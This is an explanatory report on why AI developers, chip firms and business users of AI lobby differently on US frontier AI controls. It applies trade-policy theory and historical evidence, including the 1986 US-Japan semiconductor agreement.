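# Why AI-consuming firms and AI-developing firms lobby differently on frontier AI controls

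## The firms, the supply chain and the controls in dispute

Frontier AI controls are government rules on frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on the chips, customers and capital their developers need. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By late 2026 it had also limited who abroad could use certain American models, and some American states had set safety duties for companies that train frontier models. Businesses lobby on all of these rules, but rarely as a single group.

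An AI-developing firm, or developer, trains general-purpose models and sells or releases them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known American examples. An AI-consuming firm, or business user, builds models that someone else trained into its products or daily work. Examples include a hospital that uses a model to draft patient notes and a startup that sells a coding assistant built on one. This difference shapes much of the lobbying, but it is relative, because a developer is itself a customer of companies further up the supply chain.

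### From lithography machines to office software

The companies that make chipmaking equipment are at the top of the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Its two established rivals, Nikon and Canon, have not got that technology working, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. ASML sells the machines to a handful of chip manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips.

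TSMC makes chips that other companies design. The leading designer is Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), put Nvidia's share at about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. AMD, another American company, is its nearest direct rival. Demand exceeds supply, partly because the three companies that make most of the specialised memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have struggled to keep up. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, started from the reasoning that during a shortage, a chip that goes to China is one that an American customer does not get.

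Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the chips in bulk, house them in data centres and rent out computing time. AI developers are among their largest customers. Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown. Anthropic and OpenAI use this computing power to train models and sell access to them, mostly as closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

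Business users of AI far outnumber developers. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, about a quarter of all those registered in Washington. Software companies accounted for less than a third of the corporate activity. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had 51 such lobbyists and Walmart had 28, the same number as Nvidia. These lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the counts are a poor guide to how much effort went into AI, but they do show that companies with no models of their own lobby on these subjects. Finance, health care and transport firms now find that "everyone suddenly has to take a position on AI", as one Washington consultant put it in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying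 in 2025* (2026).

Anthropic uses chips to produce models, while the coding startup uses models to produce software. Cheaper chips help Anthropic directly and the startup indirectly. Cheaper models help the startup but may hurt Anthropic. Nvidia has a different interest, because each new model is likely to create demand for chips, whoever trains it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* made this point about open-weight models, saying that how a company earns its money helps predict what it thinks of them.

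It is harder to predict how a firm will lobby when it operates at several stages of the supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, puts them in its own data centres, trains its own models on them and builds the models into products such as search. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips and run clouds, and Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its office software. ASML has taken a stake in the French developer Mistral. A limit on Nvidia's foreign sales could leave Microsoft with more chips for its American data centres but more paperwork for its foreign ones, and the company would have to decide which matters more. Researchers who study trade lobbying have found the same problem in other industries. Kalyanpur surveys their work in *How Supply-Chains changed International Lobbying* and concludes that a firm's place in a supply chain now explains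 its politics better than its industry does.

### Five kinds of control

The rules in dispute fall into five groups, which differ in whom they hurt.

| Control | Effect on the seller | Effect on the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on exporting a good | Loses foreign customers or waits for licences | Foreign buyers lose supply; domestic buyers may get more |
| Limit on using a foreign good at home | The foreign seller loses a market, and domestic rivals gain one | Domestic buyers lose an option, often a cheap one |
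| Limit on who may use a domestic model | The developer loses users and revenue | Excluded users must find another model |
| Investment screening | A company that wants capital has fewer investors to choose from | Investors lose deals or wait for approval |
| Safety duty on developers | The developer pays for tests and reports, and may release later | Business users may wait or pay more, but know more about what they buy |

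The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes American export controls, and its newest rule treats competing firms differently. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as targeting a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres when they could not buy them. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters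 if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company that builds in Malaysia may therefore escape a licence requirement that its Malaysian competitor faces, while Nvidia would presumably prefer to sell to both.

Federal and state bodies can restrict foreign goods within the United States. The Commerce Department can bar foreign technology from American supply chains, Congress often writes such bans into the annual defence bill, and states can keep a product off their own agencies' devices. The dispute over Chinese open-weight models concerns these restrictions and is between American business users who like cheap models and officials who distrust the source.

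In June 2026, Commerce also blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that the order came within days of their release. Export controls on chips take customers from chip sellers, while controls on model access take them from the developer and can cut off businesses that have already built products around the model.

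The Treasury runs investment screening. It chairs the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and it administers the newer rules on American investment in Chinese AI and chip firms.

Safety duties on developers have come mainly from the states, led by California and New York, while Congress debates federal ones. To define a frontier developer, several governments use the amount of computation that went into training a model, so that the duties apply to a few large developers and not to business users. But business users could still end up with duties of their own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and one expert, at a European think tank, feared that industry pressure would shift requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that deploy them. Developers and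 their customers therefore oppose each other over who should bear these requirements.

### Security aims and safety aims

People in these debates use "security" and "safety" almost interchangeably, but the aims differ. A control has a security aim if it is meant to keep a capability away from a hostile state, or from companies within that state's reach. It has a safety aim if it is meant to stop an AI system from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, whoever runs it.

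A chip export control may serve national security or safety. BIS (2026) gave national security as the reason for the November rule and said nothing about how carefully anyone trains a model. Someone mainly worried about safety might still support the rule because they expect fewer advanced chips abroad to mean fewer frontier developers for governments to supervise. That argument depends on the chips staying out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power.

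The June order on Anthropic's models mixed the two aims of security and harm prevention. It shut out foreigners, which is a security measure, but officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and a model with weak safeguards is also dangerous when an American uses it. In Wei and colleagues' 17 expert interviews, harm prevention came up as a goal of regulation in 15 and security in one. The interviews took place before most of the present controls existed, and none of the experts worked for a developer at the time.

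A company can support one aim and resist the other without contradicting itself, or it can support both. Anthropic lobbied on both export controls and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company may also have a commercial reason for supporting a rule that it defends on security or safety grounds, and its stated aim alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

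### How lobbying comes to light

Most of what outsiders know about lobbying in Washington comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Every quarter, companies with their own lobbyists, and the lobbying firms they hire, must report the issues they worked on, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the money involved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample each year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of reports, so the reported sums are fairly reliable. The audit does not look for people who failed to register, or for work that registered lobbyists left out. Someone who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, over three months, is not a lobbyist under the Act, so a chief executive who occasionally lobbies the White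 House need not be named. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* also discusses "shadow lobbying", in which people are paid to influence officials but do not register.

The worst gap for working out which side a firm is on is that companies must list the bills they lobbied on, but not whether they were for or against them. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the missing positions for 2009 to 2022. They used a language model to look for signs of a position in the descriptions in filings. Where the text was too vague, they used a second model trained on the network of interest groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators, reasoning that groups with similar lobbying habits will probably take similar sides. Of the 279,104 positions they inferred, about 79,000 were support and only 11,000 were opposition.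 In the rest, some two thirds of the total, the group wanted to amend the bill or was just monitoring it. The network model was right about 78% of the time and weakest at identifying opposition. The data also stop before the disputes over frontier AI. Some states ask lobbyists for their positions directly. Reinvent Albany, in *NY Should Report Lobbyists' Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026), names Colorado, Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin, and complains that New York requires only the bill number.

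The descriptions in lobbying filings can be close to useless. *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post by cainhillier on AI lobbying data, cites a late 2024 report of $60,000 that Microsoft paid to an outside firm. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance, without showing which took up the time. The word "safety" in a filing may mean protecting children online or preventing an AI system from escaping control.

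Published totals for lobbying spending differ between sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, about $4.4 million together. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the same three companies spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 22%, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. The two counts evidently include different things, perhaps because one adds outside firms' reports to the companies' own. It is therefore safer to track growth within one count than to compare figures between the two.

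Public comments are much better evidence of what a firm wants. When an agency asks for views on a proposed rule, companies answer in their own words, often suggesting replacement text, and they know that competitors and reporters will read what they write. But agencies sometimes ask for comments only after issuing a rule. BIS issued its November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force before taking comments. Any views companies gave officials while BIS was drafting it were private.

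Open letters show a firm's position, but they are weak evidence because signing one takes almost no effort. Axios reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Its absence is consistent with both its income from closed models and its chief executive's argument that a developer cannot recall open weights after release, so we cannot tell from the letter which mattered more.

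Evidence about private contacts comes mostly from journalism, and the people who describe a meeting to a reporter usually have a stake in how it looks. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence is not public. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13. Agenda-setting also leaves little trace in filings.

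Companies can spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta had set aside $65 million that year to elect state officials friendly to AI. Spending on that scale shows how much a company cares about who writes the rules, but it is poor evidence of the company's position on any particular rule, because a candidate who is "friendly to AI" might vote either way on a chip export bill.

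## What trade theory predicts about which firms will lobby

Companies seldom disclose which side of a bill they are on, so it helps to be able to predict it. Economists and political scientists have worked on this question for decades, mostly by studying tariffs. They usually assume that a firm supports whatever raises its profits. The hard part is working out whose profits a trade barrier raises, and which of the winners and losers will lobby.

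### From industries to firms

Older accounts treated all the firms in an industry as having the same interest in trade policy. In the Ricardo-Viner model, capital cannot leave the industry it is in, because a steel mill cannot make shoes. If foreign steel is cheaper, every domestic steelmaker loses from free trade, so they all lobby for a tariff. Firms in an exporting industry all lobby for trade deals. American AI companies don't always agree with one another in disputes with China, although this model would predict that they do.

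The model works badly where a country both buys and sells the same kind of product, as the United States does with cars. In 2003 the economist Marc Melitz proposed an explanation that much later work builds on. Exporting has fixed costs, such as finding distributors and learning foreign rules, which a firm pays however much it ships. Only firms with low production costs and large volumes earn enough to cover them. When two countries lower their barriers, these firms gain customers abroad, while smaller firms only face more competition at home, so the industry splits over lowering barriers. Buying parts abroad and moving production abroad also have fixed costs and divide firms in the same way. The political scientist In Song Kim added that large exporters have a reason to lobby alone if each makes its own variety of a product, because a lower tariff on that variety helps hardly anyone else.

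Very few firms gain from freer trade. Osgood's *Vanguards of Globalization* reports that 14.7% of American goods producers exported anything in 2000, 7.3% imported directly and 3.7% had factories in more than one country. The top 1% of exporters, 1,673 firms, made 80.9% of exports. Osgood also collected firms' public positions on 25 trade measures between 1991 and 2016. More than 4,300 firms had supported at least one, and only 301 had opposed any. Very large firms were hundreds of times more likely than small ones to support a given measure, although only 5.8% of the very large goods producers ever did.

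Firm size alone is weak evidence for the theory, because large firms are more active in politics on nearly every subject. Firms' ties to particular countries are better evidence. A goods producer with a subsidiary in a partner country had a 5.71% chance of supporting a trade agreement with that country, compared with 0.006% for a producer without one. Part of that gap comes from comparing global companies with local workshops. But when Osgood compared the same firm across agreements, having a subsidiary in the partner country still more than doubled the chance of support.

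Treating an industry as a single lobby still works in some cases. Cha and Osgood argue in *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions* that when an uncompetitive industry has little two-way trade and little production abroad, all its firms want protection and its trade association will fight for it. AI doesn't seem to fit this description, because American developers sell models abroad while American companies download Chinese ones, and the models differ in price and ability. The analysis should therefore probably start with individual firms rather than the whole industry.

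### The protection-for-sale formula

The best-known mathematical account of tariff lobbying comes from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*. Organised industries offer politicians contributions that depend on the tariffs they set. The politicians care about the contributions and about the welfare of voters, and choose the tariffs that give them the best combination. For each good, the result is

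t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

Here t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price, so 0.1 means 10%. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not. α is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby, and a is the weight politicians give to a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. z is domestic output divided by imports, and e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%.

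If a is 10, α is 0.1, z is 4 and e is 2, an organised industry gets a tariff of about 22%. An unorganised one gets a tariff of about −2%, which is an import subsidy, because the other lobbies' members are also consumers and want the good to be cheap. A high z raises an organised industry's tariff because producers collect the higher price on everything they make. The tariff is lower when e is high, because a tariff does more damage to the economy when it keeps out a lot of imports.

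Goldberg and Maggi, who tested the formula, point out that only three things should explain differences in protection between industries: how strongly imports respond to price, how large imports are relative to output, and whether the industry has a lobby. Organised industries do tend to get more protection. But estimates of *a* from American data have come out above 70, which would cut the 22% tariff in the example to under 3%. That is odd for a theory in which contributions buy policy. One possible explanation is that lobbying works largely by giving information to politicians who already agree. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting what each industry wants than how much of it the industry will get.

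In the original model, ordinary consumers buy the protected good. But the main customers for many goods are other firms, which can also lobby. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga added these firms to the model in 2012. *The Political Economy of Protection in GVCs* (Mayda, Ludema and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as direct political competition between domestic producers who seek protection for an input and firms that want to buy it cheaply.

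A simplified version shows what the input users change. Assume that lobby members are a negligible part of the population, so that α is 0, and that users cannot pass a higher price on to their own customers. A price rise of one dollar earns producers a dollar on each of the y units they make. It costs organised users a dollar on each of the u units they buy. With imports of m units, the formula becomes

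t / (1 + t) = (1 / a) × (y − u) / (m × e)

Suppose domestic producers make 80 units and foreign producers supply 20, with a at 10 and e at 2 as before. If no users have a lobby, the tariff is 25%. If users who buy 40 of the 100 units organise, it falls to 11%. If organised users buy 80 units, it is zero, and if they buy more than that, politicians prefer to subsidise imports. Unorganised users affect the tariff only through the weight politicians give to general welfare. A restriction can therefore survive when most users have no lobby, even if it costs users far more than producers gain.

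Exporters can also hold back protectionist interests. *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) models this effect, with national tariffs that combine the preferences of congressional districts. Chip disputes also involve exporters, but the restrictions apply to the exports themselves.

### Export limits reverse the sides

A tariff or a ban on a foreign product reduces supply at home and raises the price. Domestic producers gain, and firms that use the product as an input lose. An export limit keeps goods at home that would have gone abroad, which lowers the home price or slows its rise. Producers lose foreign sales and may earn less on domestic ones, while firms that use the product pay less.

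A firm may therefore support one kind of restriction and oppose the other without any change in its interests. Stopping chip exports to China lowers the price a developer pays for chips, while a tariff on chips from Taiwan raises it, so a developer that wants the export ban would presumably object to the tariff.

The larger an input's share of a firm's costs, the more the firm cares about its price. The percentage change in the firm's costs is roughly that share multiplied by the percentage change in price. If a ban on Chinese models raised the price of model access by 25%, a coding startup that spends 20% of its costs on model access would have 5% higher costs. If it previously had costs of $90 for every $100 of sales, its costs would rise to $94.50 and its profit would fall from $10 to $5.50. A hospital that spends 0.2% of its budget on models would have 0.05% higher costs, which its managers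 might not notice.

Suppose computing makes up 60% of a developer's costs, near the top of the range that Epoch AI found. If an export limit makes computing 5% cheaper at home, the developer's costs fall by 3%, or $300 million a year on a budget of $10 billion. If the developer passed on the whole saving, the startup's costs would fall by 0.6%. This is one reason to expect business users to say little about chip exports, even when they benefit from the limit.

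The approximation assumes that the user cannot switch to something else, and it is most accurate for small price changes. It also overstates the gain from a saving that competitors share, since the firms may all cut their prices, so a firm gains more from an advantage its rivals lack.

In a shortage, the price may not change. Suppose a chip designer can supply 100,000 chips this quarter, but domestic customers have ordered 120,000 and foreign customers 30,000. The designer keeps its price the same and fills two thirds of every order, so a developer that ordered 12,000 chips gets 8,000. If the government bars the foreign sales, the designer can fill five sixths of each domestic order, and the developer gets 10,000. The developer can then start a training run months earlier, but the cost formula gives a benefit of zero because the price has not changed.

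The designer still sells all 100,000 chips. Its loss comes later, when the shortage ends and its former foreign customers have found another supplier. A chip seller should therefore care most about an export limit when it expects supply to catch up with demand, and its arguments will be mostly about the future.

The same reasoning applies to capital, which is also an input. Inbound screening limits foreign money as an import limit restricts foreign goods. Startups seeking funds lose, while domestic investors gain because they face fewer rival bidders. Outbound screening keeps domestic money in. Investors who wanted to buy shares in foreign companies lose, and domestic startups gain if some of that money comes to them.

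Suppliers' positions are harder to predict. Mayda and colleagues show that a supplier will usually support protection for its domestic customers, because they buy more when they sell more, but has a reason not to if it also supplies the foreign firms that the tariff would shut out. Their example is the iPhone, which Chinese factories assembled from American, Japanese and South Korean parts. They examined the trade policies of 23 countries towards China, using Chinese customs records from 2000 to 2006 to measure how much of each import consisted of the importing country's own parts. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with a tariff 2.4 percentage points lower. The effect appeared mainly in products with customised parts. A chip designer with customers in several countries has a similar reason not to take sides between American and foreign developers.

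### Who will pay for the campaign

A firm that would benefit from a policy outcome will not necessarily lobby for it. Suppose a restriction earns one producer $1 billion and costs 10,000 users $150,000 each, and a serious lobbying campaign costs $500,000. The producer will pay for a campaign if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points. The users face a collective action problem. Together they lose $1.5 billion, 50% more than the producer gains, but no single user will pay for a campaign, because even certain victory would save it only $150,000.

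If all the users shared the cost, each would pay $50. Suppose, more realistically, that their campaign lowers the chance of the restriction by one percentage point. That is worth $1,500 to each user, so at least 334 must contribute for their combined gain to cover the cost, and each of the 334 would do better if another user contributed instead. If one user stood to lose $60 million, the same one-point change would be worth $600,000 to it. That is more than the campaign costs, so it would run the campaign alone and the other 9,999 would benefit for free.

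A trade association can solve the problem if it already exists and its members pay dues for other reasons, such as training or legal advice, because it then has staff and money before the dispute begins. A few big members can also cover most of the cost. But the association needs its members to agree. Small firms rely heavily on associations because they have no lobbyists of their own, and Cha and Osgood note that this causes difficulty when an industry is divided. A software association that includes both OpenAI and its customers might well say nothing about a rule that shifts duties from one to the other.

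Existing business relationships may help firms lobby together. Zhang (2022), in *Commerce, Coalitions, and Global Value Chains*, combined more than three million records of dealings between companies with over 82,000 American lobbying reports on trade. Firms connected through the same foreign partner were more likely to lobby on the same bill and to hire the same lobbyist. Such connections among an industry's leading firms raised the probability of lobbying through an association from zero to over 30%. Companies that build on the same AI model have a somewhat similar connection, although they may also be competitors.

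Osgood argues that the collective action problem now favors supporters of open trade, because a few very large firms collect most of the gains. This reverses the common prediction that protectionists will win because producers are few and their customers are many. Firms that had publicly supported trade made 56% of all corporate contributions to federal candidates through political action committees, while public opponents made less than 1%. Lobbying therefore depends on how concentrated each side is, which in AI varies by market. A handful of cloud companies and developers buy most of the advanced chips, and any of them could gain hundreds of millions of dollars from better supply, so they don't need an association to lobby for them. The buyers of model access include thousands of startups, so they should lobby much less than their total stake would suggest.

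### What the studies found

Buying inputs abroad appears to shape what firms want. *Globalizing the Supply Chain* (Osgood 2018) examines the public positions of American firms and trade associations on every free trade agreement since 1990. It finds that foreign investment and input sourcing were the main drivers of support, ahead of export opportunities and import competition, which older theories emphasize.

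American firms that could not easily leave China lobbied harder to keep trade with it open, according to *"Exit" vs. "Voice"* (2021), which covers lobbying from 2006 to 2016. The title refers to the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain. The prediction was that firms would lobby if they bought inputs from China, sold goods there or had placed a stage of their production there, and that the last group would lobby hardest. A buyer can find a supplier elsewhere, but a company that has built a factory loses much of what it spent if it leaves. The lobbying records largely matched these predictions.

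Similarly, an AI user that has spent a year adapting a model to its own data has more reason to object to a restriction on that model than one that can change providers in an afternoon. It may also have regulatory approval for a product that depends on the model.

Firms' trade policy preferences also vary with how they trade. Kim, Milner and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Global Value Chains*, surveyed executives of 214 Costa Rican firms in 2013 and 2014. Each executive saw up to five pairs of imaginary trade policies and chose the one in each pair that better suited the firm. The researchers randomly varied the policies' protection for foreign investments, cuts to trade barriers, rules on export subsidies, methods of settling disputes and flexibility of government commitments, so they could measure how much each feature affected the choice.

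Strong investment protection made multinationals over 20 percentage points more likely to choose a policy, and exporters that also imported inputs about 15 points more likely. Exporters that imported nothing cared most about strong dispute settlement, which made them almost 20 points more likely to choose a policy. The clearest finding was that agricultural and manufacturing firms did not differ significantly on investment protection, but within manufacturing, internationally active firms valued it 26.8 points more than domestic ones. Only 32 of the firms were purely domestic and the response rate was around 15%, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Answering a survey is also not the same as lobbying, but 40% of the multinationals had contacted a politician in the previous few years, compared with 28% of the domestic firms.

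*Political Cleavages over Supply Chains* (Laaker, 2024) found that many large international firms support one kind of trade barrier, strict rules of origin, although the results above suggest that such firms consistently oppose barriers. A trade agreement needs these rules to set how much of a product must come from member countries before it qualifies for lower tariffs. During the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Xerox lobbied for a rule that in effect required 80% regional content in photocopiers, and Canon lobbied against it. Both were multinationals with foreign suppliers, but Xerox's were mostly in North America and Europe and Canon's were mostly in East Asia, so a strict rule would cost Canon more.

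Zenith, which made televisions, did the same. It got its picture tubes in North America, while Sanyo and Hitachi relied on Asian ones that would now face a 15% tariff. Zenith's chairman said openly that the company would gain market share. In the third quarter of 1994 it made a profit of $9.4 million, after a loss of $14.1 million a year earlier, and he credited the rule.

Laaker then looked for the pattern across eleven American trade agreements. The sample had 5,770 mostly very large firms, of which 339 had taken a public position on rules of origin. Firms were more likely to support strict rules if they had more affiliates in the partner countries than their competitors did and used customised inputs, which are hard to replace at short notice. The number of affiliates is only a rough proxy for data on suppliers. Still, firms were almost evenly divided on NAFTA, the largest early case,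 with 64 wanting looser rules and 61 wanting stricter ones.

A firm may also support a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more, a motive that the cost formula leaves out. The remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts buyers with American headquarters. This exemption resembles a rule of origin in that it leaves some cloud companies with less paperwork than others. A safety duty might have a similar effect if a large developer already does the required tests and a smaller one would have to hire people to do them.

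Firms with foreign customers and suppliers also have reason to prefer narrow restrictions to general ones. A tariff on all imports could provoke retaliation everywhere, while a measure against one country or company hits the closest rival at less risk. *Intra-Industry Trade, Global Value Chains, and the Political Economy of Selective Trade Protection* (van Ommeren, 2025) examined barriers that eight large economies imposed between 2008 and 2019. Governments were more likely to target a single country when trade within a product category ran in both directions. The evidence on global supply chains was weaker. The study measured governments' decisions, so what firms asked for can only be inferred from it, though it lists Intel, BASF and Siemens among the multinationals that have requested this kind of protection. For AI, it suggests that a developer worried about competition will ask for limits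 on Chinese models rather than on all foreign models.

Many firms with a clear interest in a policy never speak up about it. Zhu, Waddick and colleagues (2021) collected public positions on the American tariffs against China and found that only 1.73% of large and very large American firms had openly opposed them. Multinationals and firms with more integrated supply chains were more likely to object, as the theory predicts. Firms in Republican districts were less likely to object to the tariffs, which a Republican president had imposed. Silence about an AI control may mean that a firm has little at stake, hopes that others will pay for the lobbying, or would rather not annoy the government.

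### How far the theory carries over to AI

Unlike steel, a model costs almost nothing to copy. This undermines the prediction that domestic buyers, who oppose import limits, will support export limits. When the government bars chip exports, domestic buyers can have the chips that would have gone abroad. When it bars foreigners from using an American model, domestic customers gain no access they couldn't already have had. They might even pay more, because the developer has fewer customers from whom to recover the cost of training. The exception is when computing power to run the model is scarce, because shutting out foreign users then leaves more of it for domestic ones. In general, though, business users of American models lack the reason that chip buyers have to support export limits.

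Free copying also changes who lobbies against import limits. Because developers give open-weight models away, they may lose little revenue from a foreign ban and have less reason to fight it than a foreign carmaker has to fight a tariff. The opposition has to come from users, and those who had switched from an expensive closed model could see the price they pay rise by far more than 25%.

Prices for AI also fall much faster than prices for most traded goods. If the price of a given level of ability halves every six months, a restriction that raises it by 25% delays users by about two months, the time the price takes to fall back to its earlier level. A startup may reasonably decide to wait instead of joining a coalition. This reasoning applies less to firms that always need the best available model, and not at all to chip buyers during a shortage. The closest historical evidence also involves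 chips and comes from a trade dispute between the United States and Japan in the 1980s.

The assumption about profits is the weakest part. Some people who run AI companies believe that advanced models could do enormous harm, and they may support a safety duty that costs them money or oppose a rule that would have helped them. Only cases in which belief and profit conflict can show which of them matters. A closed-model developer's support for chip export controls can't show this, because the developer would gain from the controls whatever it believed. Beliefs can even determine how a company makes money. Someone who thinks that releasing model weights is dangerous will build a company that sells closed models, and the company's financial interests will then match its founder's beliefs.

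The predictions below therefore rest on profit alone, so that departures from them are visible. Two rows describe characteristics any firm might have. Foreign sales and affiliates generally make a firm more hostile to restrictions, unless it gets an exemption that its rivals do not. Vertical integration makes the prediction less certain. For example, a developer that designs its own chips gains less than other developers from a better supply of Nvidia chips, and might quietly prefer that the shortage continue.

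| Firm | Limit on chip exports | Limit on foreign models at home | Limit on foreign use of domestic models | Investment screening | Safety duty on developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | Opposes, less urgently in a shortage | Mostly stays out | Mildly opposes | Opposes if it invests abroad | Mostly stays out |
| Closed-model developer | Supports, above all in a shortage | Supports | Opposes | Opposes limits on its own funding; supports limits on rivals' | Opposes, unless rivals would pay more |
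| Open-weight developer | Supports if it trains at home | Supports, unless the rule could reach its own models | Opposes strongly, since it cannot control who downloads | As for closed-model developers | Opposes duties to monitor or recall models |
| Business user | Mostly stays out | Opposes if models are a large cost, usually through an association | Mostly stays out | Mostly stays out | Opposes duties that fall on users; tolerates the rest |
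| Any firm with high multinational exposure | More opposed, unless exempt | More opposed, for fear of retaliation | More opposed, because its affiliates lose access | More opposed | Wants the same rule in every country |
| Any vertically integrated firm | Divided between getting chips at home and using or selling them abroad | Divided if it sells its own models and hosts other developers' | Opposes, because it loses model and cloud sales | Divided between its roles as investor and recipient | Opposes, but can spread the cost over more products |

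## Chip makers against computer makers, 1986 to 1993

In 1986 American chip makers won a trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. American computer makers had to buy those chips, but they did little to stop the agreement. By 1991 the computer makers had their own lobby and the minimum prices were gone. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives the fullest account. Irwin was on the staff of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987 and thinks the chip makers asked for far too much, but he documents the firms' positions closely.

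### What the chip makers asked for

Intel, Micron and other "merchant" firms sold their chips on the open market. IBM, the world's largest chip producer, made chips for its own computers but also bought many from other firms. High prices helped the merchants and usually hurt IBM, but both belonged to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Merchant firms had founded it in 1977 and admitted IBM and other computer makers in 1982 to gain influence in Washington. This gave the computer makers a say in what the association asked for. When Motorola considered a complaint about Japanese memory chips in 1982, IBM objected and the SIA took no action.

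Demand for computers slumped in 1985. The price of a 256K DRAM, a standard memory chip, fell from $31 to $3 in little over a year, and every merchant firm except Texas Instruments and Micron gave up making DRAMs. A government working group later attributed three quarters of the American industry's lost revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. The chip makers blamed Japan, and in June the SIA asked the government to open the Japanese market and stop unfair pricing. A draft backed by Intel and AMD also called for import limits if talks failed, but IBM and other large buyers got that provision removed.

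IBM could not stop firms from acting alone. Ten days later Micron, which was not then an SIA member, accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad below "fair value". Officials calculated fair value as estimated production costs plus a profit margin, so a company could be dumping without losing money. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed a complaint about EPROMs, another type of memory chip, and the Commerce Department opened its own case on newer DRAMs. The department's preliminary findings implied duties of up to 109% on those DRAMs and 188% on EPROMs. Japan settled on 30 July 1986, just before the final rulings were due.

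The chip makers insisted that the settlement cover prices worldwide. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) argued that duties alone would have raised chip prices only in the United States and driven computer manufacturing offshore. Tech Monitor, a trade publication hostile to the agreement, printed the SIA's statement in full. The chip makers also had their own sales in other countries to protect, and they wanted a measurable share of the Japanese market. In a secret letter, Japan's government acknowledged that the chip makers expected foreign firms' share of that market to grow from 8.5% to slightly above 20% in five years.

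### How the price floors worked

Every quarter, Japanese exporters reported their American sales and their actual and expected production costs. The Commerce Department then gave each company its own minimum price for the American market. Companies with lower costs got lower minimums, so they could still undercut their competitors. For other markets, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was supposed to monitor export prices. The only way it knew to raise those prices was to press companies to produce and export less.

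Chip makers' costs fall quickly as they gain experience, but Commerce based the first price floors on old production data. By late September 1986, the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips were still cheaper in Asia, and there were stories of smugglers driving them in from Canada and Mexico. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 would have made each trip worth over $40,000.

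In April 1987 the United States accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Japanese firms then followed MITI's guidance on output more closely. When the computer industry expanded again, there were too few chips. A 256K DRAM cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory chips normally became much cheaper over two years. Long-term contract prices in Japan hardly moved, which presumably helped Japanese computer makers compete with American ones.

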